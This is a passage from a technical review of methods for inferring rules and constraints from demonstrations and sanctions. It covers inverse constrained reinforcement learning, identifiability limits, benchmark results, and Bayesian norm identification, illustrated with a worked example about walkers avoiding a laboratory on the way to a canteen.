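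- If β is 1 and walkers also mind the smell enough to lose 5 points, only about 2 percent would take it, and the factor is about 1.3.

A learner that doesn't know whether people mind the smell can't tell whether it has overwhelming evidence of a ban or almost none.

### The stopping rule

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm stops adding constraints when the next one would reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence by no more than a chosen threshold. This divergence measures how far the predicted distribution of paths is from the observed one. Scobee and Sastry preferred this rule to one based on the probability of the whole set of demonstrations, because that probability depends on the number of demonstrations.

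A constraint that removes a share q of the predicted paths reduces the divergence by −ln(1 − q), whatever the number of demonstrations. In the main experiments the threshold was 0.1, so a constraint had to remove more than about 9.5 percent of the predicted paths. The algorithm would therefore leave out a ban that removes 1 percent of paths, even after a thousand compliant demonstrations, when the likelihood formula would favor the ban by a factor of about 23,000. More demonstrations do help rule out false candidates, by showing people doing what those candidates forbid.

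Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a simulated 9-by-9 grid. Agents started in the bottom-left corner, could move in eight directions and tried to reach the bottom-right corner by a short path. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found constraints on features, actions and states that matched the real ones. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move even if it were allowed.

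The model produced more false constraints when the threshold was lower or there were fewer demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, it could fit the observed paths closely even though many of its constraints were false.

One test used the paths of 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot-square cells. The reward was learned from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm correctly inferred that something blocked the middle of the space, but it also marked three free cells as blocked. It missed some of the obstacle's cells because the ones it had already marked made the others unlikely to be visited. A lower threshold would have caught the missing cells but could also have added more false ones.

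Scobee and Sastry count both prohibited and infeasible behavior as constraints, and their algorithm doesn't distinguish the two. In their example of a car, it would represent a speed limit of 100 km/h in the same way as the engine's maximum acceleration of 4 m/s².

The method also depends on perfect compliance. If one walker in a thousand crosses the laboratory, the algorithm drops the ban from its candidates, even if the ban exists and that walker broke it. Its probabilities are exact only when each action has one possible outcome.

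### Comparison with random behavior

In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) learn linear temporal logic formulas without assuming a known reward. They look for formulas that the demonstrator follows more closely than an agent choosing actions at random does. They still need to know which actions are available and what those actions lead to.

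Kasenberg and Scheutz measure how badly a trace violates a formula by its violation cost, the smallest number of steps that would have to be deleted for the formula to hold, with later steps counting for less. A formula scores well if the demonstrator's violation cost is much lower than the random agent's. The formula "true" doesn't score well, because neither agent can violate it. They also prefer formulas with fewer symbols, which discourages long descriptions of exactly what was seen.

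They compared a state-based version of the score, which uses only the states the demonstrator passed through, with an action-based version, which also uses the actions it chose. They ran a search program 20 times for each version and kept the formulas that no other formula in the same run beat on both score and length.

Their first test, SlimChance, has a good state and a bad state. An agent that tries to reach the good state succeeds 1 percent of the time, and an agent that doesn't try always ends up in the bad state. The demonstrator's goal was G(good), to be in the good state at every step. In three demonstrations of ten steps each, it tried every time and reached the good state once.

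With the state-based score, 18 of the 20 runs returned G(false), which no trace can satisfy, and the other 2 returned G(good), which had the same score. With the action-based score, all 20 runs returned G(good), although some also returned longer variants. The demonstrator's choices were much more informative than its results. A random agent would decline to try half the time, so by the likelihood formula above, 30 tries in a row favor a ban on not trying by a factor of about a billion.

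In the second test, CleaningWorld, a robot has to vacuum a room and recharge its battery. The intended formula was G(X(vacuum) U roomClean), where U means "until", so the robot should keep vacuuming until the room is clean. All three demonstrations were identical because the environment is deterministic. No run recovered the intended formula under either score.

The search generated the intended formula, but the simpler G(F(roomClean)), which requires that the room always becomes clean again later, had a better score. G(roomClean) was even shorter, and both of these formulas appeared in all 20 runs with each score. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the simpler formulas, and G(roomClean) in particular, may describe the behavior better, since they lead to the same demonstrations. The result therefore reflects the data more than the search, because a duty to vacuum and a duty to have a clean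 room looked the same in these demonstrations.

Comparing people with a random agent also makes it hard to distinguish rules from goals. A random agent in the building would often turn back or walk in circles, while people on their way to lunch rarely do. A formula that forbids turning back could therefore score well even if people keep going only because they are hungry. Kasenberg and Scheutz note that a reward function could represent the specification in both of their tests.

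### Comparison with other plans

In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi make a closer comparison, between what an agent did and other ways of reaching the same goal. Their algorithm assumes that the learner knows the plans available to everyone in the group. It infers an agent's plan and goal from the agent's actions, then generates every other plan that starts in the same situation and reaches the same goal. Anything that appears in an alternative plan but not in the observed one becomes a possible prohibition, unless some demonstration has shown it. Anything that appears in every demonstration remains a possible obligation.

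If the first walker takes the corridor, the corridor may be obligatory, and the courtyard and the laboratory may each be forbidden. A second walker taking the courtyard rules out an obligation to use the corridor and a ban on the courtyard, but the laboratory may still be forbidden. The algorithm doesn't generate a ban on the roof as a possibility, because no plan for reaching the canteen crosses the roof.

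The basic version of the algorithm doesn't measure how strong the evidence is. It lists the same possible ban after one walk through the corridor and one through the courtyard as it would after ten thousand such walks. Two walks favor the ban by a factor of only 2.25 under the likelihood formula if the routes are equally popular.

The algorithm also treats all alternative plans alike, however unattractive they are. Suppose a fourth route, through the car park, takes 20 steps. Nobody uses it, so the algorithm lists it as possibly forbidden. But in Scobee and Sastry's model with β at 1, fewer than one walker in ten million would choose the car park even if it were allowed, so the learner could infer almost nothing from its absence. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that differences in action costs lead to false norms, and planned to take these costs into account.

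Some of the algorithm's false obligations come from having too few demonstrations, but others would remain after any number of demonstrations. Everyone who walks to lunch is at the entrance at some point, so the algorithm can't rule out an obligation to be there. Oren and Meneguzzi suggest that these remaining obligations may be informal conventions, which agents follow because they have no alternative or because the alternatives are worse. They propose filtering out cases in which an agent had no other plan.

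The algorithm can also infer a false ban on a storeroom beyond a forbidden laboratory. Oren and Meneguzzi consider this harmless in practice, because compliant agents can't get there anyway. But the false ban could matter later if, say, someone opens a second door to the storeroom. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm avoids this mistake because, once it has added the ban on the laboratory, its predicted walks no longer reach the storeroom, so a second ban would rule out no more of them.

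Because a single violation could make the basic algorithm discard a real norm, Oren and Meneguzzi also describe a version that counts the evidence for and against each norm. The ten walks provide six cases for a ban on the courtyard, in which people could have used it but didn't, and four against. The ratio is 1.5, so the algorithm would infer a prohibition if the threshold were below 1.5. The right threshold depends on how often people break rules and how popular each permitted option is, and the learner knows neither in advance.

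The evidence that the method works is limited. Oren and Meneguzzi report that an implementation identified the required and forbidden places and actions in a simulated road network when all agents complied. But they give no figures, and the implementation left out the contexts in which norms apply.

### Complying without identifying the rule

Some recent methods learn to behave safely from compliant data without inferring the constraints. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) trains an agent to earn reward while keeping its occupancy measure (how often it visits each state and takes each action there) close to that of the demonstrators. In the canteen example, this training would discourage the agent from entering the laboratory, even if the shortcut earned more reward. But it would also discourage the agent from taking a permitted route that nobody happened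 to use.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) tries to reduce this problem with an algorithm called SafeQIL, which assumes that the learner can observe rewards but not the costs of breaking constraints. The algorithm favors what the demonstrators did and treats states outside the demonstrations as probably unsafe, but it is meant to let the agent enter some of them. It assesses how safe individual states are rather than producing a list of constraints.

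Agents trained by either method may comply with a ban without representing it as a ban. An agent may keep out of the laboratory because the demonstrators did, but its training gives it no basis for telling a newcomer that the laboratory is off limits.

Other recent work still aims to learn the constraint itself. For example, *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) shows learned collision-avoidance constraints for a quadcopter and a swimmer. These constraints mark out unsafe regions, but a region can be unsafe without anyone having forbidden it.

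## Can a learner tell a forbidden action from a disliked one?

The fact that ten people all avoid the laboratory is strong evidence of a ban only if some of them would otherwise have crossed it. Suppose the smell is so bad that only 5 percent of people would cross the laboratory if no rule stopped them. Ten walks that avoid it then multiply the odds of a ban by only about 1.7, compared with about 58 if people would choose the three routes equally often without a rule.

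Observers usually don't know whether people mind the smell, and the walks are evidence about that too. Suppose an observer starts with three explanations and considers them equally likely:

| Explanation | Share who would cross | Probability after 10 walks | Probability after 100 walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a ban. | 0 | 62% | 99.4% |
| There is no ban, but people dislike the smell. | 5% | 37% | 0.6% |
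| There is no ban, and people don't mind the smell. | 1/3 | 1% | Almost 0 |

Ten walks nearly rule out indifference but leave both the ban and the dislike plausible. A hundred walks favor the ban, but only because a few people would have crossed if the dislike were this mild. If the dislike were so strong that only one person in a thousand would cross, the observer would still put the probability of a ban at about 52 percent and a dislike at about 48 percent after a hundred walks.

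### A large penalty looks like a ban

When people avoid something, a learner can explain it by either a constraint or a lower reward. In the earlier model, reaching the canteen earns 10 points and each step subtracts 1. If people follow rewards with β at 1, a penalty of about 4.25 for the smell reduces the share who cross the laboratory to 5 percent. A penalty of 20 reduces it to about one walker in 130 million. In theory, this still differs from a ban, but no observer will collect enough walks to detect the difference.

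If people always choose the best route, a disliked action looks the same as a forbidden one until the alternatives become bad enough. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) uses a 9-by-9 grid in which each straight move subtracts 4 points, reaching the goal adds 10 and breaking a constraint subtracts 50. Suppose a penalized cell lies on the shortest path. An optimal walker takes a detour of up to 12 extra straight moves, losing at most 48 points, just as it would if the cell were forbidden. A detour of 13 extra moves would lose 52 points, so the walker goes through the cell and loses 50 instead.

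This calculation assumes that moves always succeed. In Glazier and colleagues' grid, an action fails 10 percent of the time and the walker makes a random move instead, so the real limit also depends on the risk of slipping into a penalized cell.

A detour of four moves therefore shows only that the penalty is at least 16 points. To learn more, the learner would need to observe a walker who faced a longer detour, and such detours are probably rare on a small grid that allows diagonal moves.

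### What an active constraint hides

Conversely, a learner that knows the rule may not be able to tell how much people want what it restricts. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a learner that knows the constraints and has to infer the reward. Their simplest example has one situation and two actions. Suppose, for instance, that someone drinks either tea or coffee every day, and a rule allows coffee on at most three-quarters of days. Tea is worth 0 points to this person and coffee 2.

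The model also gives the person a bonus for varying their choices, so without the rule, the ratio of coffee days to tea days would be e raised to the difference in reward. With a difference of 2, the person would drink coffee on about 88 percent of days, but the rule lowers this to 75 percent.

The learner sees three coffee days for every tea day. If it ignores the rule, it infers a difference of ln 3, or about 1.1, but if it accounts for the rule, it can infer only that the difference is at least 1.1. The true value of 2 fits the behavior, but so does 200, because someone who loved coffee that much would also stop at 75 percent.

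If coffee were instead worth only 0.4 points more than tea, the person would drink it on about 60 percent of days with or without the rule. The learner could then calculate the difference in value exactly, but couldn't tell from the person's behavior that there was a rule. A constraint is active when people are right at its limit. In this example, the rule affects behavior only when it is active, and then the learner can't tell how much the person prefers coffee to tea.

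The rule in this example limits how often the person drinks coffee. A complete ban would hide even more of the person's preference, because they would drink tea every day whether they loved coffee or hated it. Similarly, a learner that knows about a ban on crossing the laboratory can't tell from walks that obey the ban whether people would like to cross it.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's general result describes all the rewards that fit a demonstrator's behavior. Starting from one reward that fits, the learner can change it in several ways without changing what the demonstrator would do:

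- **Potential shaping:** The learner can move reward from one step to another so that the changes cancel out. For example, it can subtract 3 points for entering the corridor and add 3 for leaving it (with an adjustment if later rewards count for less).
- **Active constraints:** The learner can raise the reward for whatever an active constraint limits, by any amount.
- **Actions never taken:** In some models of choice, the learner can also lower the reward of an action that the demonstrator never takes.

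The last change doesn't require a constraint. In one version of the example without a rule, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the bonus for variety with a different one, and the demonstrator then always chooses the better action. Any difference in reward of at least 1 produces this behavior, so the learner can't tell whether the demonstrator finds the other action slightly worse or repulsive.

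They also prove that, under certain conditions, someone who obeys a constraint behaves exactly like someone with no constraint but a different reward. In the coffee example, the rule has the same effect as a penalty of about 0.9 points per cup, which reduces the difference in reward from 2 to 1.1. If coffee were worth 5 points more than tea, the equivalent penalty would be about 3.9. The penalty therefore depends on how much the person wants coffee as well as on the rule. A learner that infers a penalty of 0.9 for one person and 3.9 for another might wrongly conclude that they follow different rules.

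More recent work finds similar limits. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends earlier results to continuous states and actions. It proves that behavior in a fixed environment determines a reward only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward for situations and actions that the demonstrator has no chance of reaching. For example, if the laboratory is locked, watching more walks won't show what people think of a cupboard inside it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains why a better algorithm wouldn't help. Two rewards that lead to the same behavior also produce the same data, so no method that uses only those data can distinguish them.

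*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers model people's travel choices, notes that a learned reward can absorb constraints or beliefs that the model doesn't represent. For example, if a model leaves out a ban on trucks on a certain road, the learned reward may suggest that truck drivers dislike the road. The review also notes that two methods can produce the same policy but support different interpretations of the reward and the unobserved constraints.

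### Taking the reward as known

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the learner already knows the demonstrators' reward and only has to find the constraints. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain that various combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, and that researchers take the reward as known to make the constraints identifiable. The usual method alternates between two steps:

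1. The learner works out how to earn as much reward as possible under the constraints it has found so far.
2. It compares the result with the demonstrations. If its own policy goes somewhere the demonstrators don't, it adds or strengthens a constraint there and returns to the first step.

In the canteen example, suppose the known reward includes only reaching the canteen and a penalty for each step. The route through the laboratory is then the best, worth 8 points against 6 for each of the others. Nobody takes it, so the learner infers a ban. With the laboratory banned, the corridor and the courtyard are equally good, which matches what people do, so the learner stops adding bans.

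Stopping there matters because many larger sets of constraints would also fit. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) describe the goal as finding the minimum constraint set that best explains the demonstrations.

The known reward now determines whether the learner calls an action forbidden or disliked. If the reward is wrong, the mistake can go in several directions:

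- **A dislike becomes a ban.** Suppose there is no rule, but people hate the smell and the learner doesn't know this. It goes through the same steps as before and infers the same ban. If the smell is worth a penalty of 20, more walks will only make the learner more confident in its mistake.
- **A ban becomes a dislike.** Suppose there is a rule, but the learner wrongly believes that people would lose 20 points by crossing the laboratory. It already expects almost nobody to cross, so even ten thousand compliant walks provide practically no evidence of a ban.
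- **A preference for one option becomes a ban on another.** Suppose the corridor is shorter than the courtyard, but everyone goes through the courtyard because they enjoy the sun. A learner that assumes people only want to get to lunch quickly may infer that the corridor is forbidden.

Preferring fewer constraints doesn't prevent the first or third mistake, because when the reward is wrong, a single false prohibition may be the smallest set of constraints that explains the behavior.

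The assumption is easier to justify when the learner can first observe people without the constraint, as in Scobee and Sastry's test with volunteers. But for most social rules, nobody recorded how the same people behaved before the rule existed. Newer methods still often rely on the assumption. For example, *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) looks for a constraint that would make an agent with a known reward follow the same paths as the demonstrator.

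Liu and colleagues' survey also covers methods that infer rewards and constraints together. The identifiability results still apply to these methods if they use only behavior from one fixed environment. To distinguish a ban from a dislike, they need something more, such as an assumption about which rewards are likely.

### Benchmark results

Learning constraints can be difficult even when the learner is given the correct reward. Liu and colleagues tested four methods on five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks. They chose a limit for each task, so that the true constraints were known, and trained agents to earn reward while respecting it. They then used demonstrations from these agents to train the learners, which were given the reward but not the limit. In most of the robot tasks, they chose rewards and limits so that an agent trained without the limit would tend to break it.

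The methods work in different ways:

- **GACL** learns which actions look unlike the demonstrations and subtracts a penalty for them from the reward.
- **BC2L** trains a classifier to tell the demonstrators' behavior from the learner's, and uses it as a constraint.
- **MECL** extends Scobee and Sastry's approach to continuous movements.
- **VICRL** estimates a range of possible constraints instead of a single one, which tends to make the agent more cautious.

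The table shows how often the trained agents broke the true limit in 100 test runs.

| Task | True limit | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Position at least −3 | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | Position at least −3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | Position at least −0.015 | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | Position at least −3 | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | Position at most 0.5 | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
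| Highway, speed | At most 40 m/s | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, distance | At least 20 m from other cars | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

No method did best on every task. On the pendulum task, where the reward is higher on the side the limit blocks, even the best method broke the limit in 39 percent of runs.

A low violation rate doesn't necessarily mean that a method found the right constraint, since an agent may rarely speed only because it has learned to avoid much of what a good driver would do. GACL broke the highway speed limit least often, but its average reward before any violation was about −19, compared with about −1 for VICRL and 1 for MECL. Liu and colleagues attribute GACL's poor driving to the penalties it adds directly to the reward.

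The benchmark also doesn't test what happens when the reward is wrong, because all the methods receive the correct one. It doesn't use human demonstrators either. The highway tasks include recorded traffic, but the demonstrations come from agents that Liu and colleagues trained to obey the two limits. They point out that nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers follow. The results therefore can't show whether a learner could tell a driver who keeps 20 meters from other cars because of a rule from one who does so out of nervousness.

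### Learning how large the penalty is

Some researchers infer a penalty for each violation instead of deciding whether an action is forbidden. Glazier and colleagues' method, MESC-IRL, starts from a known "nominal" reward and looks for penalties to subtract from it. The learner predicts how often an agent would enter each cell, take each action or step on each color. It raises the penalty for anything it predicts more often than the demonstrators did it, and lowers the penalty for anything it predicts less often, until the predictions match the demonstrations.

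The penalties can represent soft constraints, which people break when they have enough to gain. But they also contain any error in the nominal reward. If people lose 5 points by smelling the laboratory and the nominal reward leaves this out, the method has to use a penalty to fit their behavior, just as it would for a rule. In a later version of the work, *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) describe the method as a way of learning both human constraints and desires, but it doesn't sort the penalties into these two groups.

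To compare their method with ones that learn hard constraints, Glazier and colleagues convert each penalty into a probability that the action is forbidden. The formula is sigmoid((penalty − σ)/σ), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and σ measures how much rewards vary in the original and learned models. A penalty of 2σ gives a probability of about 73 percent, a penalty of σ gives 50 percent, and even a penalty of zero gives about 27 percent.

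The formula uses only the size of the penalty relative to σ, so these numbers aren't probabilities of a ban in the ordinary sense. A strong dislike would get a high probability even if everyone knew that no rule existed, and a minor rule that people readily break would get a low one.

The method does work well for its intended purpose in simulation. Glazier and colleagues compared it with Scobee and Sastry's algorithm on a grid with hard constraints, counting an action as forbidden if its score was at least 0.6. Their method did better with few demonstrations and about as well with more. On random grids with penalties of 50 and unreliable movements, its errors fell with more demonstrations. However, the simulated demonstrators had no unknown dislikes that the method could mistake for constraints.

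Penalties can also represent how serious different violations are. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, give the example of a self-driving car, for which hitting a pedestrian is much worse than hitting a tree branch. Their method learns from groups of demonstrations that a person has ranked from best to worst.

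A ranking alone shows little about how much worse one violation is than another. If a person ranks a path through an orange area below a clean path, and a path through a red area below both, penalties of 10 and 11 fit the ranking as well as 10 and 100. Papadimitriou and Brown also ask how large the gaps between the groups of demonstrations are. In one simulation, a point had to move to a corner while avoiding an orange area with a penalty of 10 and a red one with a penalty of 100. The learner received 60 good, 60 bad and 60 very bad demonstrations. It identified both areas as constraints from the ranking alone. Its estimates of the penalties improved after it learned that the gap between bad and very bad was about four times the gap between good and bad.

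In another test, two simulated robots received a penalty for going past a certain position, 8 for one and 10 for the other. The new method's mean squared errors in locating these limits were 0.07 and 0.20, compared with about 70 and 103 for an earlier soft-constraint method, which tended to place the limit near the start. The new method learned from 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations, while the earlier one learned from 200 good demonstrations, some of which broke the constraint, so the comparison is between training data as well as algorithms.

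Papadimitriou and Brown's method includes a yes-or-no variable for whether something is a constraint and a number for its penalty. The model multiplies the two and adds the result to a nominal reward that it treats as known, so a "yes" means only that there is an additional penalty, which could reflect a ban or a dislike. People who ranked a walk through a room as very bad because of its smell would produce the same "yes" as people who ranked it that way because of a rule.

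More generally, whether a constraint is hard or soft doesn't determine whether it is a rule. Someone may break a parking rule to save five minutes but refuse to eat insects for any sum they are likely to be offered. The rule then looks like a soft constraint and the dislike like a hard one. "Soft" also has another meaning in this field. In Liu and colleagues' survey, a soft constraint limits the average cost of someone's behavior, so they can exceed the limit on some occasions if they stay far enough below it on others. The rule about coffee is soft in this sense.

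### When the same behavior isn't enough

Even if a robot avoids the laboratory whenever people do, it needs to learn whether they are obeying a ban or acting on a dislike. The two can lead to different behavior when the stakes, the available options or the people change. In the earlier example, building work lengthened the other routes, and a robot that had learned a penalty of 5 then crossed the laboratory despite a ban.

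Higher stakes can have the same effect. Suppose people are in such a hurry that each step subtracts 3 points instead of 1. The corridor and the courtyard are then each worth 10 − 12 = −2, while the laboratory is worth 10 − 6 − 5 = −1 to someone who dislikes the smell. People who only dislike the smell would start crossing the laboratory, and so would the robot, even if crossing it was banned.

Even a learner that knows there is a constraint can infer one that is wrong for an agent with different abilities. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that inverse constraint learning finds the states from which a demonstrator could no longer avoid failure, not only the failures themselves. For example, a cart that moves at 2 meters per second and brakes at 1 meter per second squared needs 2 meters to stop. Its only rule may be not to hit the wall, but to follow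 that rule it must never be closer than 2 meters at that speed, so the learner infers that this whole area is off limits. The inferred constraint would be too strict for a cart with brakes twice as strong, which needs only 1 meter, and too loose for one with brakes half as strong, which needs 4 meters and could obey the constraint until it was too late to stop.

Rules can also change while people's preferences stay the same. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested such a case on a grid of 36 cells with two restricted areas. The demonstrator could spend at most 2 percent of its time in each area. The learners received the demonstrator's exact visiting frequencies, so they had enough data. One learner ignored the limits and explained all the behavior by rewards, which it could assign to any cell. With the limits in place, its visiting frequencies differed from the demonstrator's by only 0.009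 on a scale from 0 to 2. When the researchers lifted the limits, the difference rose to 0.28 because the learner still treated the restricted areas as unattractive.

A learner that knew the limits but could still assign rewards to any cell did much better, with a difference of 0.02 after the limits were lifted. A third learner knew both the limits and that only the 20 edge cells could contain rewards, and its difference was practically zero. It could identify the true reward because no other reward restricted to the edge would have fitted the demonstrator's behavior.

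Finally, a dislike belongs to particular people, while a rule may also apply to newcomers who don't share their tastes. If the others avoid the laboratory only because it stinks, a newcomer with no sense of smell has no reason to avoid it, and neither does a robot that delivers trays. But if a rule keeps everyone out, the newcomer and the robot may have to take the longer route too.

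## What do violations and other people's reactions reveal?

Ten people who avoid the laboratory may be obeying a ban, avoiding a smell or facing a locked door. If an eleventh person walks through it, the door was evidently unlocked, and other people's reactions help to distinguish a ban from a smell. If a colleague on the far side tells the walker off, there is probably a rule against crossing. If several people see the walker come out and don't interrupt their conversation, crossing is probably at least weakly permitted.

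Demonstrations that contain only compliant behavior never show how people respond when someone does what everybody else avoids. That response matters because, on Hart's account, criticism of deviations is part of what separates a rule from a habit. Someone who merely dislikes a smell has no reason to criticize others for putting up with it. Observable reactions to what someone does are called sanctions. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) includes gossip, criticism, ostracism and formal punishment, along with positive reactions such as praise and smiles. Sanctions also show bystanders what counts as acceptable, and a learner can be one of them.

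### Looking at what came before a rebuke

One way to use sanctions is to look for whatever tends to precede them. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, simulate a park in which agents move around, eat and sometimes drop litter. A few agents object to litter and shout or shake their heads at those who drop it. The observer can recognize a shout as a sanction but doesn't know what provoked it. To find out, it uses association rule mining, a technique for finding things that often occur together, such as products that shoppers buy on the same trip:

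1. The observer records what the other agents do.
2. Whenever one agent sanctions another, the observer extracts the last few actions of the agent at fault, for example the last three.
3. It counts how many of these episodes contain each action or sequence of actions.
4. Anything that appears in a large enough share of the episodes becomes a candidate prohibition.

The algorithm also considers repeated actions, because a group might tolerate one dropped wrapper and object to the second.

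In an example with ten episodes, eating and littering each appear in all ten, and moving appears in four. With a threshold of 50 percent, the candidates are eating, littering, eating before littering, and littering before eating. A threshold of 100 percent removes only the last. Eating remains a candidate, although nobody in the park objects to it, because every agent that got shouted at had eaten before it littered.

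Savarimuthu and colleagues solve this problem by having the observer ask another agent which candidates are real norms. Agents that eat without littering could also help, since nobody shouts at them. But the algorithm uses only episodes that end in a sanction, which excludes these agents.

To learn an obligation from a violation, a learner has to compare it with similar cases that drew no objection. Suppose a waiter shouts at a customer who has ordered, eaten, paid and left. None of these actions caused the shout. The waiter shouted because the customer left no tip, which doesn't appear in the record. The learner has to find similar visits that ended quietly and look for a step that this one lacks.

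### Weighing a crossing against "no norm"

Cranefield and colleagues, whose six forms of norm can express a ban on entering the laboratory, developed a method that learns from walks that draw no rebuke as well as from those that do. For each possible norm, the method tracks the odds, which are how probable the norm is relative to the hypothesis that there are no norms. Odds of 2 mean that the norm is twice as probable. The method uses odds because several norms can hold at once, such as a ban on the laboratory and a duty to visit the canteen. Their probabilities therefore don't have to add up to 1.

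After each walk, the learner multiplies the odds of a norm by two factors. The first is the probability of the route if the norm exists, divided by its probability if there are no norms. The second is the same ratio for the reactions the walker met along the way.

Calculating these factors requires a model of how people behave. In the model, each walker first decides whether to comply with norms. Those who comply choose at random among the routes that break no norm, and the others choose at random among all routes. If someone breaks a norm, another person has a 99 percent chance of noticing and, if they notice, a 99 percent chance of reacting. At every step there is also a 1 percent chance that somebody punishes the walker for a reason unrelated to norms.

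Suppose that the three routes are equally popular, that 99 percent of walkers comply with norms, and that someone crosses the laboratory. For a ban on the laboratory, the factors are as follows:

- **Route:** Without norms, the chance of a crossing is 1/3. With a ban, only the 1 percent who ignore norms can cross, and a third of them do, so the chance is 0.01 × 1/3. The factor is 0.01.
- **Reaction, if there is a rebuke:** With a ban, the chance of a rebuke is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. Without norms it is 0.01. The factor is about 98.
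- **Reaction, if there is no rebuke:** With a ban, the chance of silence is 0.99 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 0.02. Without norms it is 0.99. The factor is also about 0.02.

The next table shows the products, along with the results for a lower compliance rate and for a walk through the corridor.

| What the observer sees | Effect on the odds of a ban at 99% compliance | Effect at 70% compliance |
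|---|---|---|
| A walk through the corridor | × 1.5 | × 1.35 |
| A crossing that nobody punishes | × 0.0002 | × 0.006 |
| A crossing that somebody punishes | × 0.98 | × 29 |

At 99 percent compliance, a punished crossing barely changes the odds of a ban. The rebuke is 98 times as likely if there is a ban, but the crossing is 100 times less likely because few people would break the rule, so the two effects nearly cancel out. At 70 percent compliance, the crossing is only about 3.3 times less likely with a ban, so the evidence from the rebuke outweighs the evidence from the crossing. With these parameters, a punished crossing favors a ban whenever compliance is below about 98.98 percent.

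The rebuke still matters a great deal at 99 percent compliance, because silence would have been strong evidence against a ban. Suppose the learner starts with odds of 0.5 for a ban, the value Cranefield and colleagues used, and sees ten walks that avoid the laboratory. The odds rise to about 28. If the eleventh walker crosses the laboratory, the odds stay at about 27 if someone objects but fall to about 1 in 180 if nobody does.

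The calculation also shows a problem with treating the compliance rate as known. Suppose a hundred people in a row cross the laboratory and somebody tells off every one of them. Most onlookers would conclude that there is a ban and that people keep breaking it. But a learner that keeps the compliance rate fixed at 99 percent multiplies the odds of a ban by 0.98 each time, which leaves them at about a seventh of their original value. To reach the sensible conclusion, the learner would have to revise its estimate of how often people comply.

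A rebuke can be consistent with more than one norm. If someone is rebuked for going straight from the entrance into the laboratory, this supports a ban on entering the laboratory and an obligation to go from the entrance into the corridor equally. If someone else goes from the entrance into the courtyard and nobody objects, that is evidence for the ban, because the walk would break the obligation but not the ban. To distinguish a general ban on the laboratory from a ban on going there straight from the entrance, the learner would need to see how people react when someone enters it from the corridor by a side door.

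### Results on simulated journeys

Cranefield and colleagues tested the method with simulated agents traveling through a graph of 35 nodes. In each run the learner saw up to 100 journeys, and the researchers averaged results over 50 runs. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021), which later described the experiment, reports that seven of the 1,932 possible norms were real.

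The researchers scored the learned norms by the journeys they allow. Precision is the share of journeys allowed by the learned norms that the real norms also allow. Recall is the share of journeys allowed by the real norms that the learned norms also allow. An agent following learned norms with low precision breaks real norms, and one following learned norms with low recall avoids things it is free to do.

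The researchers also compared the method with the rule mining of Savarimuthu and colleagues and with Oren and Meneguzzi's comparison of alternative plans. The table shows the average results after 20 journeys with sanctions.

| Chance that an agent ignored norms | Bayesian method: precision / recall | Rule mining: precision / recall | Plan comparison: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
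| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 60% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The Bayesian method did much better than the others, which inferred so many false norms that they treated nearly every permitted journey as forbidden. The Bayesian method's recall remained fairly high even when every agent ignored the norms. The agents' routes then contain no information about the norms, so the method can infer them only from sanctions.

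Precision was only 65 percent, so about a third of the journeys that the learner considered acceptable broke a real norm. With more data, the learner mainly found out what it was allowed to do. When 1 percent of agents ignored norms, recall rose from 43 percent after one journey to 96 percent after 20, while average precision rose only from 63 to 65 percent. The learner was also cautious by design, since it adopted the norms with the highest odds even if "no norms" was more probable. In nearly every run it adopted 18 norms, although only seven existed.

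The contribution of sanctions is less clear. Cranefield and colleagues report that in a separate experiment, in which 30 percent of agents ignored norms, adding sanctions raised precision but lowered recall, possibly because some agents received punishments unrelated to norms. Yet they conclude that sanctions substantially improve recall.

The test conditions also favored the method. The simulated agents chose their journeys by the same procedure the learner assumed, and the real norms were drawn from those the learner's language could express. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that this language may have put the other methods at a disadvantage, but they consider the comparison valid because it measures behavior. They also treated all routes to a goal as equally attractive and did not test conflicting norms.

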